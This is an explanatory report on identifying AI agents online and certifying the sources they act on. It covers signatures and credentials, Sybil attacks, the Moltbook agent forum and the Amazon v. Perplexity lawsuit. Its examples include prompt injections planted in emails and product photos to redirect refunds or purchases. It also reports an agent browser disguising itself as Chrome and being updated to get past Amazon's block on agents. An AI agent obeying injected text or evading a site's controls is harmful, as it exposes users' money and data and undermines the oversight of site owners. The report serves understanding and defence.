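# Identifying People and AI Agents Online, and Certifying the Sources They Act On

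## Why it matters who is acting and who vouches for a source

Agent identification means working out whether a person or a program took an action online, which program it was, and for whom it acted. An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as filling in forms or making payments, rather than only answering questions. Automated software has used the internet for decades, but most logins, usage limits and terms of service are based on the assumption that a person is at the keyboard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a summary of a closed workshop in Washington, reports that the lawyers, technologists and former officials there agreed that it is still very hard to tell who is acting, on whose behalf and with what intent. Agents also act on web pages, messages and tools that other people wrote,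 so somebody has to vouch for those sources too.

### A request to a hotel

Travellers now use AI agents to search for, compare and book hotel stays, according to PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Give Hotels a New Guest to Impress* (2026). Marketplace's *What role will AI play in travel and hospitality?* (2026) reports that Marriott's executives were asked about agents on an earnings call. Suppose a hotel receives a message from an agent it has never dealt with. The agent asks the hotel to move a guest's three-night booking to the following week and waive the change fee because the airline has cancelled the guest's flight.

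The guest, the hotel, the agent and the company behind the agent are all *players*, meaning anyone or anything whose actions matter in this exchange. The hotel is also the *relying party*, the player that must decide whether to accept the request. To decide, it must answer four questions.

A hotel may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with a person or software. Some agents identify themselves, but others work inside the customer's browser or app. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, that these may look exactly like the customer. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that the problem is worst when people give their agents their passwords, which many already do.

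If the hotel is dealing with software, it may also need to know which software. One product name can cover thousands of running copies. Each running copy is an *instance*, and the company or person that runs the software is the *operator*. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, noted that engineers have often blurred the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one instance of it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, further distinguished the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions, tools and passwords), the process running on a particular machine, and the authority that someone has passed to it. What the hotel needs to know depends on what it plans to do. It needs to identify the instance to block one copy that has gone wrong, and the operator to send a bill.

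The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*. *Delegation* means passing limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. *Authentication* means checking that a party is the one it says it is, and *authorization* means deciding what that party may do. Flanagan stresses that either one reveals little about the other. The hotel may know exactly which software is calling but not whether the guest allowed it to handle the booking. It may also have good proof of permission without knowing the name of the person who gave it.

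The hotel needs to know whether it can rely on the information, because an agent with valid permission may still be wrong about the flight. The agent may have misread an email, or a fraudster may have sent the guest a false cancellation notice. The notice could also contain a line telling any agent that reads it to request a refund to a different card. Placing text where an agent will read it, so that the agent takes it as an instruction, is called *prompt injection*. *Trustworthiness* here means how far a source can be relied on to be accurate and safe and to act within its authority.

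An agent that only checks whether a hotel has rooms free on Friday can stay anonymous, and Flanagan notes that a service may not need to identify an agent at all. For requests where identity does matter, the standards work is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) present most of the problem as open questions: what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how it can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie that action back to a human's approval. They also limit the project's first effort to agents inside enterprises, leaving external agents from untrusted sources, as in the hotel example, for later.

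### Signatures and credentials

Most proposals for answering the hotel's questions use digital signatures. A signer first generates two linked strings of bits: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message, the signer's software feeds the message and the private key into a function, which outputs the signature. The signer then sends the message with its signature. The recipient feeds these and the public key into a checking function, which returns yes or no. A yes means that someone used the matching private key on exactly that message. If even one digit of the booking date is changed, the check fails. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains the method and why it is useful, which is that anybody can check a signature without being able to forge one, because forging it would require the private key.

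A signature ties a message to a key but doesn't show whose key it is, and anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second. Somebody has to state that the key belongs to a particular company, or that its holder is allowed to take a particular action. A *credential* is a signed statement of this kind that a relying party can check. One example is the certificate that a browser checks when it opens a secure website.

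*Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general scheme, which has an issuer, a holder and a party that checks the credential. The overview was written for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards. In the hotel's case, the scheme could work as follows.

1. The issuer, here the travel site where the guest booked, checks the guest's login and asks what the agent may do. It then writes a statement: whoever holds this public key may change the dates of this booking, for no more than 40 euros extra, until noon on Friday. It signs the statement with its own private key.
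2. The holder, here the agent, stores the signed statement and keeps its own private key.
3. The agent presents the statement to the hotel. The hotel replies with a fresh random number, and the agent signs the number with its private key.
4. The hotel's software checks the issuer's signature on the statement, the agent's signature on the random number, the dates, and the issuer's list of withdrawn credentials.
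5. The hotel decides whether it accepts this issuer's word on this matter, and whether its own rules allow the change.

The random number stops a thief from using an intercepted statement, because without the private key the thief cannot sign a number that the hotel has only just made up. Alkhraishi and colleagues compare this kind of check to a police officer holding the photograph on a driving licence next to the driver's face. Many agents today use a much weaker method, a fixed password-like string called an API key or bearer token. NIST points out that these strings prove nothing about who presents them, so anyone who finds one in a log or a configuration file can use it.

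A credential stops working when it expires or when its issuer revokes it. Expiry needs no action from anyone because the end date is part of the signed statement, and a short lifetime limits the damage from theft. Revocation is for problems that arise sooner, such as the guest changing her mind or the agent's key leaking. The issuer marks the credential as withdrawn in a public list. W3C's version stores the status of many credentials in one long string of ones and zeros, so a hotel can download the whole string without telling the issuer which guest it is looking up. Revocation doesn't help if the relying party skips the lookup or uses an outdated copy. And if a thief obtains the issuer's private key, false credentials will pass the signature check. W3C is drafting a further defence, in which issuers publish compact fingerprints of the credentials they issued.

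### Why identities have to last and be countable

Several ordinary tools for keeping order assume that players have lasting, countable identities, so that yesterday's offender is recognisable today and the service can tell whether a hundred accounts represent a hundred players.

Liability has to fall on somebody who can pay. Agents have no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so a loss has to be traced through the agent to its operator or principal. Flanagan again uses the example of a trip, in which an agent exceeds the budget or buys something its user had told it not to buy. Deciding who bears the loss requires knowing which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. The workshop participants at the Institute for Security and Technology expected liability rules to affect identification in turn: platforms will demand strict identification and detailed logs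 if they bear the losses, and customers will be slow to use agents if the losses fall on them.

Bans fail against a player who can come back under a new name, and rate limits fail against a player with many names at once. If a hotel allows each account 20 price queries a minute, a company with 500 accounts can make 10,000. Multiple accounts also distort votes and review scores. For the same reason, the number of accounts registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, cannot be taken as its number of members. Identities used for a vote need to last only until the count is over, but a reputation has to follow the player from one deal to the next and resist praise from the player's own spare accounts.

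None of this requires real names. Ford and Strauss, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2008 that online accountability usually breaks down because identities are disposable, and that anonymity is wrongly blamed. A banned spammer opens another free email account. Someone with one lasting pseudonym could stay anonymous and still have something to lose by misbehaving.

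Lasting identifiers do reduce privacy, and with agents the loss may be large. Flanagan contrasts a record that a person visited several airline websites with a record that the person told an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and arrives in time for a job interview that the employer must not hear about. If every service sees the same identifier for that agent, the services can pool what they know about its user.

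### The Sybil attack

In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur proved that a service cannot, in general, count its participants without outside help. He studied peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work with no central operator. Such a system might keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single dishonest machine can destroy it, but the extra copies give no protection if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur called this a *Sybil attack*, in which one party creates many identities to pose as many parties.

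He assumes conditions that favor the defender. Every message arrives, nobody can break the cryptography, and the honest machines follow the rules. But the machines start with no knowledge of each other and communicate only through messages, and no authority vouches that each machine has only one identity. To check whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different machines, a machine can either test them itself or rely on the word of identities it has already accepted.

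A system can test whether identities belong to separate machines by setting them a task that one machine could not do alone: reply within a short interval, store a large quantity of random data, or solve a computational puzzle. This limits cheating but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker with, say, fifty times the resources of the weakest honest machine can present fifty identities. Harder puzzles do not help, since they shut out the weakest honest machines first. The tests must also run simultaneously, or the attacker can reuse one computer to pass them in turn under any number of names. Storage tests can avoid this problem by repeatedly demanding new excerpts of the stored data, but then honest machines must keep their disks full of test data.

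Vouching does no better. Suppose a machine accepts any newcomer that *q* accepted identities vouch for. Once the attackers hold *q* identities of their own, whether through *q* colluding machines or a few powerful ones, those identities can vouch for any number of fakes. Even a single weak attacker can gain extra identities if the honest machines test newcomers at different times. The attacker presents one identity to one group of *q* machines, a second identity to another group, and so on, and each group vouches for the identity it saw. With *C* honest machines, the attacker ends up with *C*/*q* identities, rounded down. For example, if the rule required 10 vouchers, 1,000 honest machines would let one weak computer pass as 100.

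A system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same moment, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of dishonest participants. Douceur believed that no large system can meet these conditions.

The proof doesn't rule out relying on an authority, and many systems do so without their designers quite realising it. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisations that assign them. A change in how computers obtain addresses could have suddenly removed the network's protection. A service that asks for a phone number or a payment card today relies on the phone company or the bank in much the same way. The proof also doesn't guarantee that an authority will be careful or honest.

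AI agents make the attacker's job easier. Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can copy them and run many instances at once, and that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. By Douceur's reasoning, an operator who can pay for a thousand instances can also pass a thousand resource tests.

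### Cheap pseudonyms

A player may also use many names one after another, dropping each once it gets a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation a community can sustain when getting a new name takes almost no money or effort.

An illustration with invented numbers, none of them taken from their paper, gives the basic trade-off. A trader earns 10 in every period of honest dealing. A sum due next period is worth 0.9 of the same sum now (0.9 is the discount factor). One act of cheating brings in an extra 50 at once. If the other traders respond by excluding the cheat permanently, the cheat loses 10 in every later period, and the value of that loss today is

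0.9 × 10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.9³ × 10 + … = 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 90.

Exclusion deters cheating because the 90 a cheat would lose in future trade is more than the 50 gained. But suppose a new identity costs 1. The cheat can then take the 50, buy a new identity and keep trading, ending up 49 better off and able to cheat again next period. To make this unprofitable, a new identity must cost more than 50, and honest newcomers must pay that price too. A newcomer who expects to trade for six periods would earn about 46.9 in present value, so would do better to stay away. One who expects to trade for seven would earn about 52.2 and come out slightly ahead.

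Friedman and Resnick's model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, players from a large population meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both defect, each gets 0. Everyone can see the full record attached to each name, and newcomers replace a fixed share, α, of the players every period.

Players who can't change their names can keep up almost complete cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. This punishment fails if players can freely take new names, because an offender can return as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to defect against everybody forever after a single offence. This works in theory, but in practice one malicious player or one mistake ends cooperation for the whole community.

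One convention does survive, which Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Veterans defect against newcomers at least some of the time, and newcomers who put up with it become veterans. This makes starting again under a new name unattractive, so veterans behave. The average payoff per period is about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. If a tenth leave, that is roughly 0.95, against 1 for full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does appreciably better, given a large population, a small but nonzero rate of mistakes, and α below 0.3. So a community can't simply drop its distrust of newcomers by becoming friendlier. As long as people can change names freely, something has to discourage fresh starts, and it will burden honest newcomers as well as returning cheats.

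The paper gives examples from the early web. Sellers on eBay would wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to established buyers immediately. When people traded Magic cards, the one without a reputation had to send a card first and hope to get one back. In an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, a girl who said she was 15 kept up a deception for months. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

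Because people differ in what they can afford, an open entry fee is not as clean an alternative to treating newcomers badly as it looks. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which α is 0.1 and a fee weighs one hundredth as much on rich players as on poor ones. Cheating gains 1, so a fee has to exceed 100 to deter the rich, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 from the whole game.

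Their preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks that the applicant has not had one before, then uses a blind signature to sign the new pseudonym without seeing it, so it knows that the person has a pseudonym but not which one. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation. It also brings back the authority that Douceur's proof calls for, since somebody must make sure that two applicants are different people. Somebody must also decide how wide a community is. One identifier for all online auctions makes a bad record harder to escape, but a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys may have good reason to want a separate identifier for each.

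The model is based on the optimistic assumption that the public record is accurate. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, because users apparently feared getting them in return.

### Identity, authority and trustworthiness

Suppose all the hotel's checks succeed. The agent's signature traces to a known operator. The credential has not expired, the issuer has not revoked it, and it covers a change of dates on this booking. The hotel now has good evidence of the agent's identity and authority, but no evidence that the airline cancelled the flight.

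*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), a late draft of the W3C standard, builds this limit into its definitions. *Verification* establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, but not that the statement is true. The standard leaves *validation*, the decision about which issuers to believe on which subjects, to the relying party. If the agent could pass on a cancellation notice signed by the airline, the hotel would have much better grounds for waiving the fee, because an airline is in a position to know about its own flights. The airline's signature on a statement about the guest's health would give the hotel very little reason to believe it.

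Proof of identity is also a poor guide to conduct. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that identifies an agent cannot guarantee what it will do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly complains that the identity systems now being built for agents show who is visiting a website but leave its owner to guess whether to let them in. *Certification*, a third party's statement that something meets a stated standard, can provide some of the missing evidence about conduct. For instance, a laboratory might certify that the operator's software withstood a set of prompt-injection attacks. The hotel would then rely on the laboratory's choice of attacks and on the operator not having changed the software since.

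Loosemore advises services to check any evidence an agent brings and, separately, to limit the action itself, since some agents will bring no evidence. The hotel can check the flight with the airline. It can also send refunds only to the card used to pay, ask the guest to confirm before it moves the booking, and email a receipt with a way to undo the change. These precautions work equally well when the message comes from a person.

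## Moltbook: a network for agents that could not tell who was an agent

Moltbook is an online forum that opened to AI agents at the end of January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with topic boards, comments and upvotes, but only agents may post and people may only read. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, built it with help from his own AI agent. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agent users five days after he began building it. Agents appeared to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and denouncing humanity, and screenshots spread widely. What the posts revealed about AI depended on whether agents had written them unprompted, which the site had no way to check.

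### How an agent joined

Agents usually reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on its owner's computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner installs a text file of instructions from Moltbook, and the agent registers by sending one request to Moltbook's server, with no password or other proof. A person then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. According to a copy of the instructions on skills.cat, the account's status is "pending" before this confirmation and "claimed" after it.

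The agent also adds Moltbook to its *heartbeat*, a timer that makes OpenClaw work through a list of recurring tasks. Each time the timer goes off, the agent downloads Moltbook's current checklist, looks at the feed and may write a post or comment.

Confirmation on X connects an agent to an owner, or at least to somebody's X account, but it is not evidence that a language model writes the agent's posts. Moltbook's server accepts a post from any program that sends the agent's API key, including a short script that submits text a person has typed.

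### 1.5 million agents, 17,000 owners

Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, examined the site on 31 January. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that within minutes he found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about what each visitor may see, but Moltbook had not set any. Nagli could read the API keys of all the registered agents, owners' email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. With an agent's key, anyone could post as that agent. He could also rewrite existing posts, and he changed one to prove it. Moltbook's team fixed the last vulnerability at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after he first contacted them.

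While the database was open, an agent's name on a post was poor evidence that the agent had written it. One widely shared post seemed to show an agent urging others to develop a secret language. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that people had staged it by exploiting the site's weaknesses.

The database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Fortune (2026) wrote on 2 February that this finding alone could undermine the mythos around the site.

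Nagli himself had inflated the number of agents. Wiz warned that anyone could register millions of accounts with a simple loop, but did not say how many he had registered. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* cites a post on X in which he put the number at 500,000. Fortune (2026) gave it as 1 million on 6 February. If the 1.5 million agents included all of his accounts, removing them lowers the ratio to about 59 agents per owner if he registered 500,000, or about 29 if he registered 1 million.

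Many of the remaining accounts did nothing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 120,811 accounts, about 8% of 1.5 million, had posted by 9 March. They also found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles had only one agent. From this they concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, but one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. Moltbook was in effect relying on X to count people, so anyone with many X accounts could carry out a Sybil attack.

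The number of agents per owner also does not show who writes the posts. An owner may dictate every word of a single agent's posts or leave a hundred agents to run by themselves.

### Li's timing method

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to separate the two kinds of account by their behaviour, starting with when they posted. Moltbook's early instructions told agents to check in every four hours or more, a schedule known as the heartbeat. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may tell an agent to post at any moment.

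Li measured evenness with the *coefficient of variation* (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. If an account's posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours apart, the mean gap is 4.2 hours and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the CoV is about 0.1. If the gaps are 0.2, 9, 1, 20 and 0.8 hours, the mean is 6.2, the standard deviation is 7.6 and the CoV is about 1.2. Dividing by the mean puts accounts that post hourly and accounts that post daily on the same scale.

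Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. Li published two versions of the study five days apart. The first required three posts per author. The second required five, covered more days, and excluded comments from the timing analysis.

| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
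| Authors with enough posts | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (CoV below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear (0.5 to 1.0) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The human-influenced share rose by 18 percentage points between versions, so the result depends heavily on the length of the record and the choice of accounts. The second version's figure, 54.8%, is a share of only the authors with five or more posts. The 5,387 human-influenced accounts are just under a tenth of the 55,932 in the data. The method cannot classify the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts.

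Li then traced six themes that had made headlines back to the first post that used certain keywords. The accounts that first wrote about consciousness, cryptocurrency and "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans, all had irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear range. Li could not classify the first accounts to write about secret languages or "my human", but Moltbook's own instructions had suggested talk of "my human". No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that people had probably staged most of the famous episodes.

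That is weak evidence, because few accounts were autonomous. If Li had picked four authors at random from those with enough posts, there would have been about an even chance that none was autonomous (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Also, the first account to use a word such as "existence" may not have made the theme popular.

Timing gives better evidence of mass automation and shared control. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected up to about 5 February (131,399 of 405,707), and posted nearly all of theirs on that one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four, although their comments varied more than a typical account's, which could point to several operators. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports even clearer automation by an account called Hackerclaw, which published 4,999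 posts in a single minute on 31 January. Only a program could post that fast, but it could just as easily have been a script with no language model as an agent.

### Other causes of irregular timing

A heartbeat sets when an agent checks the site, but the agent may decide not to post. Suppose an agent checks in exactly every four hours and posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits. In the long run, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). If it posts on a quarter of its visits, the CoV is 0.87, which falls in Li's unclear range. It counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits, even though no person is involved however often it posts.

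Moltbook also changed the schedule during Li's study, which used data from 27 January to 10 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instructions and found that the interval between check-ins dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Suppose an agent posted at every check-in, with five four-hour gaps before the change and twenty half-hour gaps after it. Its mean gap would be 1.2 hours with a standard deviation of 1.4 hours, giving a CoV of about 1.17. Li's thresholds would classify this agent as human-influenced even though it followed the schedule exactly.

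Software often works in bursts, too. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their 40-day record, counting both comments and posts. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet all the signs pointed to automation. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. Crashes, internet outages and laptops going to sleep would also make an unattended agent's timing irregular.

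Regular timing does not prove autonomy either, because an operator can write every post personally and have a scheduler publish one every four hours. Li concedes that operators could imitate a heartbeat, but argues that doing so would make them less flexible and might still leave traces in the content.

Li scored posts for signs of human direction, such as advertising or reports of finished tasks, and found no significant association with timing (p = 0.20). The owners' X profiles had no significant association with timing either. In the first version of the paper, both correlated weakly with timing, and Li offered this as confirmation of the method. In the second version, Li interprets the lack of correlation as a sign that timing and content measure different things. That is possible, but the new result removes the independent support for reading irregular timing as human influence.

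The meaning of "autonomous" is also unclear here. As 10a Labs points out, owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. An owner could tell an agent once to preach the end of humanity and never intervene again. The agent would post on schedule and count as autonomous, even though a person had chosen its message. Timing can show, at most, whether someone intervened from day to day.

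### The shutdown test

Li relied mainly on an unplanned shutdown to validate the method. The security breach forced Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to the study. When the site returned on 3 February, it had reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated accounts came back first.

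These figures do not fit the rest of the study. The overall share of irregular authors is 54.8% in the second version, whereas 36.9% is almost exactly the share in the first, which also contains the same 87.7% and test statistic. Li seems to have carried the test over without rerunning it under the new classification. A gap between 87.7% and 54.8% would still be large, but the 87.7% needs recalculating as well.

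A separate analysis in the same paper puts the autonomous share at 47.9% for 3–6 February, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. Li explains the increase by saying that heartbeat agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says the same agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. The 47.9% figure and the earlier six-hour figure could both be right because they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other.

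Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. If it began on the evening of 1 February, it lasted 44 hours. Other records suggest that the site was still running after Li's starting time. 10a Labs logged spam posts until 20:53 on 31 January, and Nagli found that he could edit live posts shortly after midnight. Li's own data include 101 comments from the four prolific accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down whichever start time is correct.

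Even if the figures are correct, the reasoning has a problem. If every agent needed a person to reconnect it, the first to return were those with attentive owners. But an attentive owner might restart an agent within the hour and then let it write without direction.

Li says the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. Li also acknowledges having no posts of known origin to check the method against. A better test would use accounts set up for the purpose, some running unattended and others prompted by hand, and measure how often the method classified them correctly.

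### What Moltbook changed, and what later studies found

On 8 February Moltbook limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. Almost all of the drop was in comments, because new agents had rarely posted more than a few times. Limits per account, such as these, do little to stop someone with many accounts.

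Moltbook also began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before their posts became visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle to 25 February, while 10a Labs dates the first check on posting to early February. An earlier version may already have been running, since 60% of posts in the week before 25 February were marked as verified. The puzzle was meant to keep people out, unlike the tests websites normally use to block software. But 10a Labs notes that a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model, so a correct answer does not show that an agent wrote the post. According to the copy of the instructions on skills.cat, "trusted" agents skip the puzzle.

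In the week after 25 February, the share of posts marked as verified fell to 28%, and most of the rest stayed pending. But daily posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The puzzle clearly did not prevent these increases, though it may not have caused them, because Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time.

Meta bought Moltbook in March. Vishal Shah, a Meta executive quoted by The Decoder, said the site had established a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". A reliable link between agent and owner would help fraud victims find someone to hold responsible, but it would not show whether the owner or the agent wrote a particular message.

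Studies of the forum as a whole have not settled who was an agent. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts. As in human communities, a few accounts produced much of the activity, and interest in a post faded over time. Unlike in human communities, upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. These patterns describe the accounts as a group, so they cannot show whether a person was behind any one of them.

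Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 202,213 posts from 19 April to 3 May, after Meta's purchase. They looked for posts in which authors spoke for AI agents as a group, for instance about their rights or the threats they faced. In the sample for their main analysis, only 26 of 227 authors made strong claims of this kind, and two of those 26 wrote 44% of the claims. The apparent shared view among agents came mostly from a handful of accounts. Cha and Kim could not tell whether instructions or training had inclined those authors towards the subject, and could not verify that every account belonged to an AI.

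## Amazon v. Perplexity: must an agent say what it is?

Moltbook admitted only agents and could not tell when a person was typing. Amazon has the opposite problem, because it built its store for people and some customers now send software to shop for them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can search the store and place orders. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself, and Perplexity declined. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the case led to the first federal appeals ruling on how the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to AI agents.

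### Shopping inside a customer's account

Comet has three parts, according to a brief supporting Perplexity from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group. An ordinary browser runs on the customer's computer. A feature called the Assistant works inside that browser. The AI models that choose each step run on Perplexity's servers. For example, a customer logged in to Amazon might ask the Assistant to buy a 12-pack of batteries.

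1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's request.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular product.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends the next request to Amazon. The cycle repeats until the Assistant has placed the order.

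Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, and they do not need the customer's password. When a customer logs in, Amazon gives the browser a *cookie*, a unique string of characters that the browser sends back with every later request. Amazon receives the same cookie whether the customer or the Assistant clicks, so it can tell from the cookie whose account is in use, but not whether software is using it.

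Browsers also send a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the browser, its version and the operating system. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes Chrome's, which contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari" as well as "Chrome". Websites have long searched the string for a familiar name and withheld features from browsers they did not recognise, so browser makers added their rivals' names to get the full page. Comet went further and sent exactly the same string as Chrome. A string of its own would have let Amazon count the Assistant's visits, apply special rules to them or block them.

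The maker of a program chooses its user-agent string, and any program can send Chrome's, so the string is much weaker evidence than a cryptographically signed request. It also identifies only a type of software, not the running copy or the customer's instructions to it.

### How the dispute began

Amazon first complained to Perplexity in November 2024, about an earlier feature called "Buy with Pro". According to Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, the feature was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

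Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025, at first for subscribers paying $200 a month. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's version of what followed. Amazon detected the Assistant and contacted Perplexity on 4 August, and a Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. In October Perplexity made the browser free to everyone. Amazon sent its final demand on 31 October and sued on 4 November, under the CFAA and a similar California law.

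### Amazon's case for identification

An agent in a logged-in account can spend the customer's money and see their order history, so an attacker who controls the agent can too. Kaba cited reports that a single click could make Comet's assistant steal data, and that Comet would follow a link in an obvious phishing email to a scammer's website and then ask its user for bank details. Educated Guesswork describes how someone could also hide a prompt injection in a product photo on Amazon's own pages, causing agents to send purchases to the attacker or write fake reviews. Nobody has a complete defence against such attacks. If Amazon could tell which sessions involved an agent, it could watch them more closely or require the customer to confirm a new delivery address.

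Amazon also has to count people for its advertisers, who pay for ads shown to humans. When Comet loads a page, the ads load too, even if only software examines them. Amazon says it must find these views and remove them before it bills advertisers. Finding them would have been simple if Comet's user-agent string had identified the Assistant. According to the complaint, Amazon's engineers spent significant time analysing network traffic and browser data to separate the Assistant from ordinary customers, and Amazon's losses were well above $260,000.

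Kaba also wrote that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Customers may blame Amazon for the result. In its public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon argues that a store's owner is best placed to judge which software is safe to let in.

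The security and billing problems are real, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to use a label to keep agents out. Its advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and an agent can ignore every sponsored product.

### The case against a duty to identify

Perplexity's argument starts with the customer, who has an account and wants help using it. According to CX Dive, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in people's right to hire labour or have an assistant. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said in The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* that agents should have the same rights and responsibilities as human users. On this view, a shop has no more right to know that a customer used software to place an order than that the customer dictated it to a secretary. Perplexity also says Comet stores passwords only on the customer's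 device.

Amazon would probably have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself. Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the string that Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation says covers only products sold on Amazon. An outside agent can compare Amazon's prices with those of other shops. The foundation's brief cites an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. That figure cannot be applied to online shopping, but it shows why a seller might want to keep comparison tools away.

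Browsers other than Comet also identify themselves as Chrome. Educated Guesswork points out that Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's user-agent string and that Brave often does something similar, so that websites will treat them properly. If a website can use its terms to demand that agents declare themselves, it could also forbid ad blockers and sue the maker of any browser that hid one.

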